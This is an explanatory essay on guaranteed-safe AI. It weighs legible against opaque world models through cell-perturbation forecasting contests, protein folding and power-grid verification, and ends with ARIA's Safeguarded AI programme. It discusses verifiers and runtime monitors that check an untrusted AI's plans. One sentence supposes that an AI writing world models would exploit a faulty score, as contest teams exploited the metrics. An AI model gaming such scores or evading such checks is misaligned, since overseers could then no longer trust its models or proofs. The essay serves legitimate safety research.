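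The random networks also produced equally plausible explanations. Among the 100 features that one model ranked as most important, 21 were already known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 when the model used the random map. Checking whether the explanations mentioned familiar cancer genes therefore couldn't have distinguished the two networks.

*Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects in inflammatory bowel disease* (2023) had reached a similar result for a different disease. Connections from a pathway database did no better than the same number of random ones. The database was far from complete, and only a third of the genes in the data belonged to any of its pathways.

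Removing most of a network's connections doesn't have to reduce its accuracy, but labelling the remaining neurons doesn't make them legible. If a neuron called "DNA repair" is just as useful when its inputs are random genes, an auditor can learn very little from its name about what it computes. The concept models for bird photographs had the same problem.

The random controls don't prove that the pathway maps are wrong. If tumour growth changes the activity of hundreds of genes at once, the average of almost any 20 of them will reflect it, so a true pathway has no advantage. The real map might be more useful for predicting what happens when a drug blocks one pathway, because then it matters which genes belong together. Caranzano and colleagues suggest trying the comparison on bacteria, whose gene networks are simpler. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) claim in *Biologically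 informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* that training can remove false connections by itself. If so, the connections that remain after training might be more trustworthy than the original map.

The explanations can also change from one training run to the next. When *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023) trained identical networks on the same data, the interpretations varied with the random starting weights. Some neurons scored as important only because of their position in the network. The paper recommends controls for this, such as training on shuffled labels to see which neurons still look important when there is nothing to learn. Developers of wired networks have seldom used such controls.

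A stricter solution would be to measure the activity of some pathways separately and require the matching neurons to predict it. These networks usually learn only from the final outcome, such as whether a tumour has spread, much as the heat-pump and car blocks were tuned only to total demand.

### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

The closest test of a world model in cell biology is to predict how every other gene will respond when biologists change one gene's activity. They call this change a perturbation, and they can now perturb hundreds of genes in one experiment and count the RNA molecules in each cell.

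The largest opaque models for this task are foundation models, which learn from the RNA of millions of cells before being adapted to a particular problem. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested five of them and two other deep networks, GEARS and CPA, on the leukaemia data described earlier. The networks trained on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the remaining pairs.

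Every network had a substantially larger error than the additive forecast, which used no data on gene pairs. None of the networks was better at finding interactions than a baseline that assumed nothing in the cell would change. They rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and those predictions were usually wrong. For most genes, three of the networks made the same prediction regardless of which genes the experimenters had changed.

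A second test asked about single genes that the models had never seen anyone perturb. Here Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a simple linear model:

*Y* ≈ *G* *W* *P*ᵀ + *b*

*Y* is a table of gene activity with one column per perturbation. *G* describes each measured gene with a short list of numbers, *P* does the same for each perturbed gene, *W* combines the two, and *b* is each gene's average. No deep network consistently beat this linear model, or even *b* alone. The only method that consistently beat all the others was the same model with a *P* learned from perturbations in a different type of cell. Learning from millions of unperturbed cells added very little.

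To keep the comparison fair, they asked the developers of the networks to review the code. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. Other researchers found much the same. *Systema* (2025) compared three networks with simple averages on ten datasets and found that they performed comparably. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, reported a simple method that beat the best deep networks.

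The additive forecast is about as legible as a model can be, because each term is the measured effect of one gene, and anyone can repeat the measurement. On these tests, requiring legible structure would not have reduced accuracy compared with the opaque models available. But both the additive model and the networks could be far from the best possible forecast, because the 5,035 interactions are real structure that the additive model leaves out and the networks failed to learn.

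### Disputes over how to score the forecasts

Some researchers think the scoring was at fault. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) mentions a rebuttal that the metrics are badly calibrated. For example, suppose a perturbation changes 30 genes out of 1,000 by one unit each. A network gets 15 of these exactly right, predicts no change in the other 15 and makes errors of 0.2 units on the 970 genes that didn't change. Its total squared error is 15 + 970 × 0.04, or about 54. A forecast of no change for every gene has a lower error, 30, although it is no use to a biologist who wants to know which genes respond.

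This can't explain everything that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found, because they got the same overall result when they scored only the genes that changed most. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), a review, notes that foundation models do better on some metrics in several newer benchmarks. It describes the question as open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports another favorable result for a simple method, on four datasets.

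The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, hoped to settle such questions with a public contest. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the first contest, in which more than 1,200 teams predicted how human stem cells would respond when experimenters reduced the activity of particular genes. One of the three metrics measured the average error across all genes, and almost every model did worse on it than a simple baseline. The rules set no extra penalty for this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics. Teams could improve their score on one of those by exaggerating the size of every predicted effect. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that suitably transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models.

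The winning team combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded to earlier perturbations. The team said that AI alone hadn't consistently beaten statistical baselines. A purely statistical method came third. Altos Labs won the prize for the best average rank across seven metrics with a neural network first trained on about seven million cells. The opaque approach therefore did best on the broadest comparison, but that comparison included only the 50 entries that had scored highest on the original metrics.

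This matters for guaranteed-safe AI because an AI that writes world models to earn a high score will exploit a faulty score at least as readily as these contestants did. People could read a legible model and ask why every effect was too large.

### Cells that no team had seen perturbed

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set a harder task, with six metrics instead of three. Teams had to predict the effect of reducing gene activity in cell types for which they had only measurements of undisturbed cells. They could train on any other data.

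DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the results and relays the organisers' analysis.

| Team | Score | Main data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencers | 0.440 | Its own atlas of perturbations in over 200 types of cell | Statistics that weight earlier experiments by how relevant they are |
| FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.335 | 222 datasets from 128 studies | Separate modules for the direction of each change, its size and the variation between cells |
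| X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.326 | Over 37 million cells, some from its own experiments | A foundation model combined with measured effects and a statistical correction |

At least the top five teams started from real measurements of the same perturbation in other cells, then adjusted them for the new cell. This was usually possible because public data for two common cell types covered 298 of the 300 genes in the test. FlowState came second without a pretrained foundation model. A team member said that handling the prediction tasks separately makes it easier to understand how the model reaches a result.

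Illumina credits both its data and its algorithm for the win. Its lead over FlowState was about five times the gap between second and seventh place, but no other team had Illumina's atlas, so we can't tell from the contest how much each contributed. The results do show that a modular method built from public data can match a foundation model trained on tens of millions of cells.

FlowState's modules make its forecasts easier to check, but they don't explain how the cell works. An engineer could test the direction module on its own by counting how often it correctly predicts that a gene becomes less active. But the module doesn't identify which molecule causes the change, so it gives an auditor less reason to trust it in unfamiliar conditions than a correct mechanism would.

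All the leading models had trouble predicting how responses differ between types of cell. In the validation round, the ten best models predicted responses to the same perturbation with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 across different cells, while the measured similarity was 0.55. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. In the final test, accuracy dropped for a line of brain tumour cells in which perturbations affected far more genes than in the other two lines.

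In the earlier evidence on epistasis, the effects of two genes mostly added up within one type of cell, but the effect of a single gene can differ greatly between types because it depends on everything else in the cell. A legible model that gives each gene one fixed effect might therefore work well in leukaemia cells and badly in brain tumours. Opaque models have not learned this dependence well so far either, and David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that current models add little to a direct measurement from another cell line.

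### Protein structure prediction

Opaque models clearly won in the neighbouring field of protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For decades, researchers tried to predict that shape from physics by estimating the forces between atoms and searching for the arrangement with the lowest energy. In 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 entered a blind test on proteins whose structures were not yet public. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The runner-up, which also used neural networks, had an error nearly three times as large, and purely physical methods had already fallen behind.

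The Arc Institute says AlphaFold had an impact because it became accurate enough for biologists to use in practice, and it wants models of cells to reach that level of accuracy too.

The physical methods failed even though their laws were correct. A folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one, so small errors in the calculated forces between thousands of atoms can favour the wrong shape. Amino acids far apart on the chain may also end up touching, and moving one part can shift many others, so calculating each part separately wouldn't work.

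The gap between AlphaFold and physical models of protein folding is probably the best example in biology of a legible model losing a lot of accuracy. It is not a strict measurement of that loss, because AlphaFold learned from far more known structures than anyone had used to set the constants in a physical model, and its network also has knowledge of geometry built in. Its internal numbers are still mostly opaque, and nobody has turned them into a readable theory of folding that predicts equally well.

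### Why the two cases came out differently

The amount of data is part of the answer. AlphaFold could learn from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. It also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so these sequences contain evidence of which amino acids touch.

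Perturbation datasets contain far fewer experiments than cells. The 2025 contest had about 300,000 cells but only 300 perturbations, with roughly 1,000 cells for each. Adding cells makes the measured effect of a perturbation more precise but doesn't show what a different perturbation would do.

Measurement quality also differs. Laboratories can often locate the atoms in a protein very precisely, but RNA counts from single cells contain a lot of technical noise, and several leading teams in 2025 used averages over many cells instead. RNA is also only part of what determines a cell's behaviour. In *How did we get a regression model to the top*, Turbine, a company that entered the 2025 contest with a simple regression model, calls RNA a "fingerprint" of an internal state that nobody can observe. But Turbine also says that, with relevant data, forecasts of some effects can come close to the reproducibility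 of the experiments. For those effects, no model, legible or opaque, has much room to improve.

The systems also differ. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, at least for proteins with a single stable shape, but a list of active genes determines a cell's response far less, because that also depends on the cell's proteins, surroundings and history.

It is hard to say how much each of these matters. Models get better results from perturbation data than from data on undisturbed cells, which suggests that the right data would help a great deal. Researchers could find out more by training the same opaque and legible models on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 perturbations, and repeating some experiments to measure the noise. If the opaque model became more accurate than the legible one as the data grew, cell modelling would begin to resemble protein modelling, and the loss of accuracy from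 legible structure would have been small so far only because data was scarce.

Even then, AlphaFold could serve as an opaque block in a hybrid model of a cell, because a laboratory can check the atomic positions it predicts. If a single opaque network predicted the whole cell's response, an auditor would have no such intermediate result to check.

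## What lost accuracy does to safety guarantees and to competitiveness

An opaque model that predicts better than any legible one can still be useful in guaranteed-safe AI, because the AI that proposes actions doesn't have to use the same model as the verifier that checks them. The grid controller could plan with a neural network trained on records from millions of households, while the verifier uses a coarser model that engineers have audited. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build the AI that proposes actions.

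The controller's plans are therefore as good as its own forecasts allow. If the legible model is less accurate, the verifier will reject some of those plans, but the controller can use its better forecasts to pick the best plan that the verifier would approve.

This arrangement works less well when a plan is safe for a reason that only the opaque network has learned. For example, the network may have learned that half of a seaside town is empty in February. If the legible model doesn't include this, the verifier will reject a plan whose safety depends on it.

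### Deliberate overestimation

The checking model must allow for everything that can happen, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what will. For example, "The load will stay below 95 megawatts" can be true and useful without giving the exact load. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every effect relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, to be sound, meaning that it overestimates the range of possible outcomes.

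Suppose a rule matches each state of a detailed system to the states of a coarse model that describe it. The coarse model is sound if, whatever the detailed system does next, the coarse model allows a next state that describes the result.

Suppose a substation's load can change by at most 2 megawatts every ten minutes, and a coarse model records only which 5-megawatt band the load is in. If the load is between 80 and 85, ten minutes later it will be between 78 and 87, so the model has to allow all three bands from 75 to 90. After an hour the real load can't be above 97 megawatts, but the model allows anything up to 115. If the limit is 100, the verifier can prove the plan safe only for the first half hour.

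With 1-megawatt bands, the overestimate disappears, because a change of 2 megawatts is exactly two bands. The model then has five times as many states but is just as readable, so the coarser bands only save computation. Their error counts as accuracy lost to the legibility requirement only when nobody can audit the finer model.

### Leaving out the probabilities

One way to overestimate is nondeterminism, which means listing what people might do without giving probabilities. The accuracy lost depends on how much the author leaves open.

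Suppose a controller delays charging for 20,000 cars across a region, each of which would draw 7 kilowatts. The verifier has to allow for the extra load from drivers who override the delay, and the specification permits a 1-in-10,000 chance that this load exceeds the allowance.

| Assumption about the drivers | Extra load to allow for |
|---|---|
| Each has a 5% chance of overriding, independently of the others | about 8 MW |
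| The same, but the chance could be anything from 3% to 8% | about 12 MW |
| Any number of them may override | 140 MW |

The last assumption requires no knowledge of drivers, and anyone can check it by counting cars, but it makes the delay pointless. The middle assumption does not specify how the average driver behaves, but still relies on individual differences largely cancelling out among 20,000 drivers. It adds only 4 megawatts to the figure from the first assumption.

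An auditor would have to look closely at the assumption that drivers override independently, though. A radio report about possible power cuts could make thousands of them override at once, which the first two models treat as practically impossible. The range has to be wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful, and the author's honesty about what she doesn't know matters more here than her choice of mathematics.

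### A safe plan refused

The numbers in this example are invented. A charging plan leaves a substation 6 megawatts below its limit, and the specification allows at most a 1% chance that the load will ever reach the limit. Every hour, the spare capacity falls by 1 megawatt with probability *p* and otherwise rises by 1 megawatt. If *p* is below one half, the chance that *k* megawatts of spare capacity will ever run out is

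(*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*.

A precise model gives *p* as 0.30. The chance of an overload is then (3/7)⁶, or about 0.6%, and the verifier permits the plan. A legible model gives only a range for *p*, from 0.30 to 0.36. The verifier has to use the worst case, 0.36, which raises the chance of an overload to (9/16)⁶, or about 3%, so it rejects the plan.

If the precise model is right, the plan was safe by the operator's own standard. Rejecting it harms nobody, but the operator loses whatever the plan would have saved. An uncertainty of only 6 percentage points in *p* made the bound five times higher.

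The controller can respond by proposing a plan that uses less power. With the legible model, the verifier approves plans that leave 9 megawatts spare instead of 6, so the controller could charge about 430 fewer cars at that hour. It would then lose 3 megawatts of capacity rather than the whole plan. That loss would hardly ever matter on a substation that is rarely near its limit.

Whether losing 3 megawatts makes the system uncompetitive depends on the alternative. A controller without a guarantee would use that capacity. But grid operators have so far kept learned controllers out because they lack guarantees, so the alternative may be the existing control system. If that system keeps 15 megawatts spare, the controller with the coarse legible model is still an improvement.

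### When the model is wrong

Now suppose the precise model is wrong and *p* is really 0.36. The verifier still calculates a risk of 0.6% and permits the plan, although the true risk is about 3%. The proof contains no mistake, and because the plan wasn't refused, the operator has no sign that something is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this kind of failure. Suppose the verifier proves that a plan is safe for *n* steps according to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

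(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

With *ε* = 0.0001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.905. So even if the model is right 99.99% of the time, a proof of perfect safety can leave a 9.5% chance of harm. To bring that below 1%, the developers would have to reduce *ε* to about one in 100,000 or limit the proof to 100 steps. If each step is an hour, a 100-step proof covers about four days, while a 1,000-step proof covers about six weeks.

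The bound is pessimistic, because most errors in a model don't cause an overload. But engineers would need about 30,000 hours of records without a model error, or nearly three and a half years, to be 95% confident that *ε* is below one in 10,000. Those records would mostly come from ordinary operation, not from the unusual plans that a controller's search can find.

Average forecast error doesn't distinguish a vague model from a wrong one. Widening the range for a parameter makes the forecast less precise but also less likely to be false. A legible model with ranges wide enough to reflect its uncertainty can therefore support a stronger safety guarantee than an opaque model with a smaller average error, because nobody knows where the opaque model fails.

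### Objections that apply to any world model

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI often point out that proofs are about symbols, so they apply to the world only as far as the model fits it. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but those proofs didn't guarantee that the parachute would work. Critics also doubt that anyone could measure a system such as the human body in enough detail to set a simulation's starting conditions. A customer who receives a proof about a machine also can't easily tell whether her machine is built the way the proof assumes.

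These objections are serious, but they apply equally to a world model that is an opaque network. A network also needs starting measurements, and a hidden fault in the wiring would defeat a proof based on either kind of model.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This is a good answer to someone who prefers another safety method, but it is less convincing to someone who suspects that a guarantee with honest uncertainty included will be too weak to be worth what it takes to get.

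Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that a world model doesn't solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit." Somebody still has to convince him that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the time listing specific dangers and estimating how likely they are. But the need to convince him is a reason to want a legible model, since he could judge an opaque one only by its past record.

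He also argues that formal tools can't handle neural networks with even a few billion parameters. That would be a problem for proving how such a network behaves in general. In the arrangement described here, the verifier only has to check the actions the network proposes, so it doesn't have to analyze the network's weights.

### Machines that make DNA

Hatfield-Dodds is especially doubtful about a proposal to require proof that each sequence made by a DNA synthesis machine is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He could well be right if the proof required predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person.

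Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI reply that a check could deliberately overestimate the danger. It could reject the sequence of any virus whose proteins might get it into a human cell. That would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. A cruder check, which needs hardly any biology, would reject everything not on a list of approved sequences. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an easier near-term goal, a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens.

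However, the cell-entry check misses DNA sequences that encode toxins, which can hurt people without any virus entering a cell. A crude model can overestimate one danger and still be unsound because its author left out another. The check might not be fully legible either, because predicting which proteins can attach to a human cell would probably require an opaque network like AlphaFold.

### Whether the checker must be as capable as the AI

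Some critics argue that a perfectly readable world model only as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would be little help in judging the plans of a much more capable AI. They conclude that a useful checking model would have to predict the world almost as well as the AI it checks. If so, people would first have to write something close to a readable general intelligence.

Supporters answer that a checking model needs deep knowledge of only a few subjects, whereas GPT-3 had a little knowledge about almost everything. A detailed model of the human body could show that a chemical is safe to swallow without containing any law or economics, even if the AI that designed the chemical had extensive knowledge of both.

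This reply works when the specification mentions only a few quantities and those depend mainly on things that people can model. A specification about line loads on a grid mostly meets that condition, but one that forbids a chatbot from ever giving harmful advice does not. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that checking such a rule would take a very detailed world model, because the effect of a piece of advice can depend on many kinds of facts about the user's life.

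Nondeterminism doesn't help the chatbot either. If the model allows every response that people sometimes have to a message, some of those responses will be harmful, so the verifier will reject every message. Critics who call these overestimates vacuous are probably right about systems that talk freely to people. Hatfield-Dodds's prediction that explicitly written software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best also applies most strongly here, although he was discussing software meant to replace general AI systems rather than check them.

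Nobody has settled the many cases between the grid and the chatbot. One critic's test case is a factory that builds robots and is largely designed and run by AI. Its machines are easier to model than people, but it contains far more software, equipment and human workers than a substation. A working demonstration on even a small factory would be more persuasive than further argument from either side.

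### Who would pay

Even if the method works, critics doubt that companies and governments would accept the expense while their rivals use AI without guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the cost is spread over time. A thorough set of tests has to be repeated for every new AI system, but good specifications and efficient verifiers can be reused, so checking each new system costs much less.

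That is plausible for the cost of writing and auditing a world model, at least if the world it describes doesn't change too fast, but it isn't true of refused plans. The legible model leaves 3 megawatts unused every evening at every substation where the verifier uses it. Better planning AI may even increase the loss, because a more capable controller would find more ways to use the spare capacity.

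A law that required guarantees would place the same burden on all competitors in one country. For agreements between countries, Dalrymple and colleagues point to nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could verify what the others were doing. They hope that proofs will allow similar agreements about AI between parties who barely trust each other. Each party would have to accept the world model behind the proofs, and it is hard to imagine a government accepting an opaque model from a rival. Legibility could therefore help make the burden politically acceptable.

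### Opaque parts with stated error limits

If the heat-pump block in a hybrid model is a neural network, engineers could state a limit on its error, such as 2 megawatts whenever the temperature is between −10 and 20°C. The verifier would add that limit to the network's forecast and wouldn't need to analyze how the network produced the forecast. Dalrymple and colleagues describe methods that can automatically work out such conditional limits, called contracts, for a system's components. NeuralGCM is a working hybrid of this kind, although its network would still need an error limit before a verifier could rely on it.

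The error limits of separate blocks add up, so ten blocks that are each within 1 megawatt give a total within 10 megawatts, because the verifier has to allow for all ten being wrong in the same direction. Feedback makes the error larger. Suppose that forecasting 1 megawatt too much demand changes the forecast price, which adds another 0.5 megawatts to the error, and that each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total error is then 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 megawatts. If each round added 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total would be 10 megawatts. Error limits for separate blocks are therefore of little use in a strongly entangled system.

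The limit itself is also hard to justify. If the network is small enough, a verifier can prove that its output never exceeds 40 megawatts, but not that real heat pumps never draw more than the network forecasts. Engineers have to establish that by measuring heat pumps, as they would for a legible block.

### Certificates that are hard to find and easy to check

Some overestimates exist only because an exact check would take too much computation. In her 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann hopes to reduce this problem with neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence implies that a system is safe, and checking one takes much less computation than finding it. As with proofs, an untrusted AI can find the certificate.

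One kind of certificate assigns a danger score *V* to every state of the system. The checker has to confirm three things:

1. *V* is never negative.
2. *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the average value of *V* after the next step is no higher than it is now.

If all three hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of *V* at the start. In the substation example with *p* = 0.30, the score *V* = (3/7)^*k* works, where *k* is the spare capacity in megawatts. It equals 1 when there is no capacity left, and its average after one step is

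0.7 × (3/7)^(*k*+1) + 0.3 × (3/7)^(*k*−1) = (3/7)^*k*,

which is exactly its present value. The starting score with 6 megawatts spare is 0.6%, so that is the bound. The checker doesn't have to simulate any evenings.

Nobody could write down such a formula for a real grid, but an AI could train a neural network to produce the score. If the checker finds a state where one of the conditions fails, the AI can use that state to improve the network. Nobody has to understand the trained score, because checking the three conditions is enough.

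So a certificate can be opaque without weakening the guarantee, and it may let the verifier use a more detailed legible model than it could otherwise handle. But a certificate can't correct errors in the model. If *p* is really 0.36, the average score rises by about 11% at every step, and the bound no longer holds. A checker that uses the wrong value of *p* will still accept the certificate.

### Watching the system while it runs

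Developers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens once the controller is running. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest switching to a trustworthy backup if the observations don't fit. Simply turning off the controller isn't always safe, for example when it is driving a car with passengers. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring is a way to check that. This answers some critics' objection that anyone who really had a guarantee wouldn't need monitoring.

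How quickly the monitor detects an error depends on the error. If the model caps the change in load at 1 megawatt per hour and the load changes by 4 in an hour, the monitor can react at once. If the model gives *p* as 0.30 and the true value is 0.36, single hours look normal. A standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 370 hours of data, or 15 days, to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

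Monitoring helps more when the verifier approves plans only for a short time. In one arrangement, the verifier proves that the backup controller could still return the system to safety after the next step or two, then checks again. It doesn't try to prove that the main controller will be safe indefinitely, so the model needs to be accurate only over those few steps.

Dividing a long period into short ones doesn't by itself remove the risk. With *ε* = 0.0001, a 24-hour guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.76%, but after 1,000 hours of daily renewals the bound falls back to about 90.5%. The bound improves only if the monitor catches errors before they cause harm. That is realistic for a line that heats up slowly, but much less so for a DNA sequence that someone has already made and released.

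A monitor can check an opaque world model in the same way, since it needs only the model's forecasts. A legible model is more useful after the alarm, because engineers can see which block's forecasts were wrong.

### Narrow domains

Guaranteed-safe AI is easiest when the world model describes a system that people designed. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates a program from one language into another. The verifier has to show that the two programs do the same thing, and the world model consists of little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The rules of the languages are already written down, so requiring a legible model loses almost no accuracy.

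Even a formally verified system can rest on a wrong model of its hardware. Attackers have broken into such systems by exploiting the physical properties of hardware that the proofs assumed would behave as designed.

Other projects model processes that are less tidy but still limited in scope. The University of Oxford (2025) describes one that uses probabilistic models of business processes to give numerical guarantees for the AI systems that manage them. ARIA's programme page describes another on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes. People set up these processes, so modellers can learn many of the rules by asking. But staff don't always follow the rules, and modellers need data to learn how they deviate.

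Supporters argue that many narrow systems could together cover much valuable work. Critics have asked what fraction of the economy that would be, and nobody has produced a good estimate. The target in Ammann's thesis is applications that would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature. That would justify the programme's budget many times over, but it is small next to what companies expect to earn from general-purpose AI.

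### What the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to build the whole arrangement. According to ARIA's funding page, £18 million was to go to a non-profit that would develop the machine-learning part, and ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA then cancelled that part of the programme.

Dalrymple, who was still the director, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had already concluded that he would probably not select any of the teams. The money went to the programme's tools for writing, storing and checking mathematical models and proofs.

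ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, such as energy networks, though it let the existing projects finish. Those applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than giving everyone a general-purpose chatbot. According to the programme page, progress in AI had disproved the assumption that dangerous models might not become openly available.

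Ammann took over as director, and her thesis of May 2026 makes cybersecurity the initial focus. Her reasons are that AI is making cyberattacks easier and that formal methods have already worked in this field. In an earlier American programme, verified software on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But the work of proving software correct grew too fast as programs got larger, and AI may now be able to do much of it. She also writes that a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verifiers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

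ARIA's call for proposals followed on 20 May 2026, and the programme has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks what they build.

None of the reasons ARIA gives for this is about prediction error in legible models of the physical world. The programme hadn't compared legible and opaque models of a power grid and found the legible ones less accurate. An organisation might be reluctant to publicise such a problem, but that isn't evidence that ARIA had one.

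The change affects what people will learn from the programme. Requiring a legible model should reduce accuracy least in software, so success in cybersecurity would show that AI can produce proofs on a large scale but reveal very little about models of households, cells or the climate. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, she sets a more modest aim in her thesis than certified control, which is to make the models easier to audit. She suggests that verifiers may have to check whether these models are consistent instead of whether they are correct. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists another call for applications that year as an open question.
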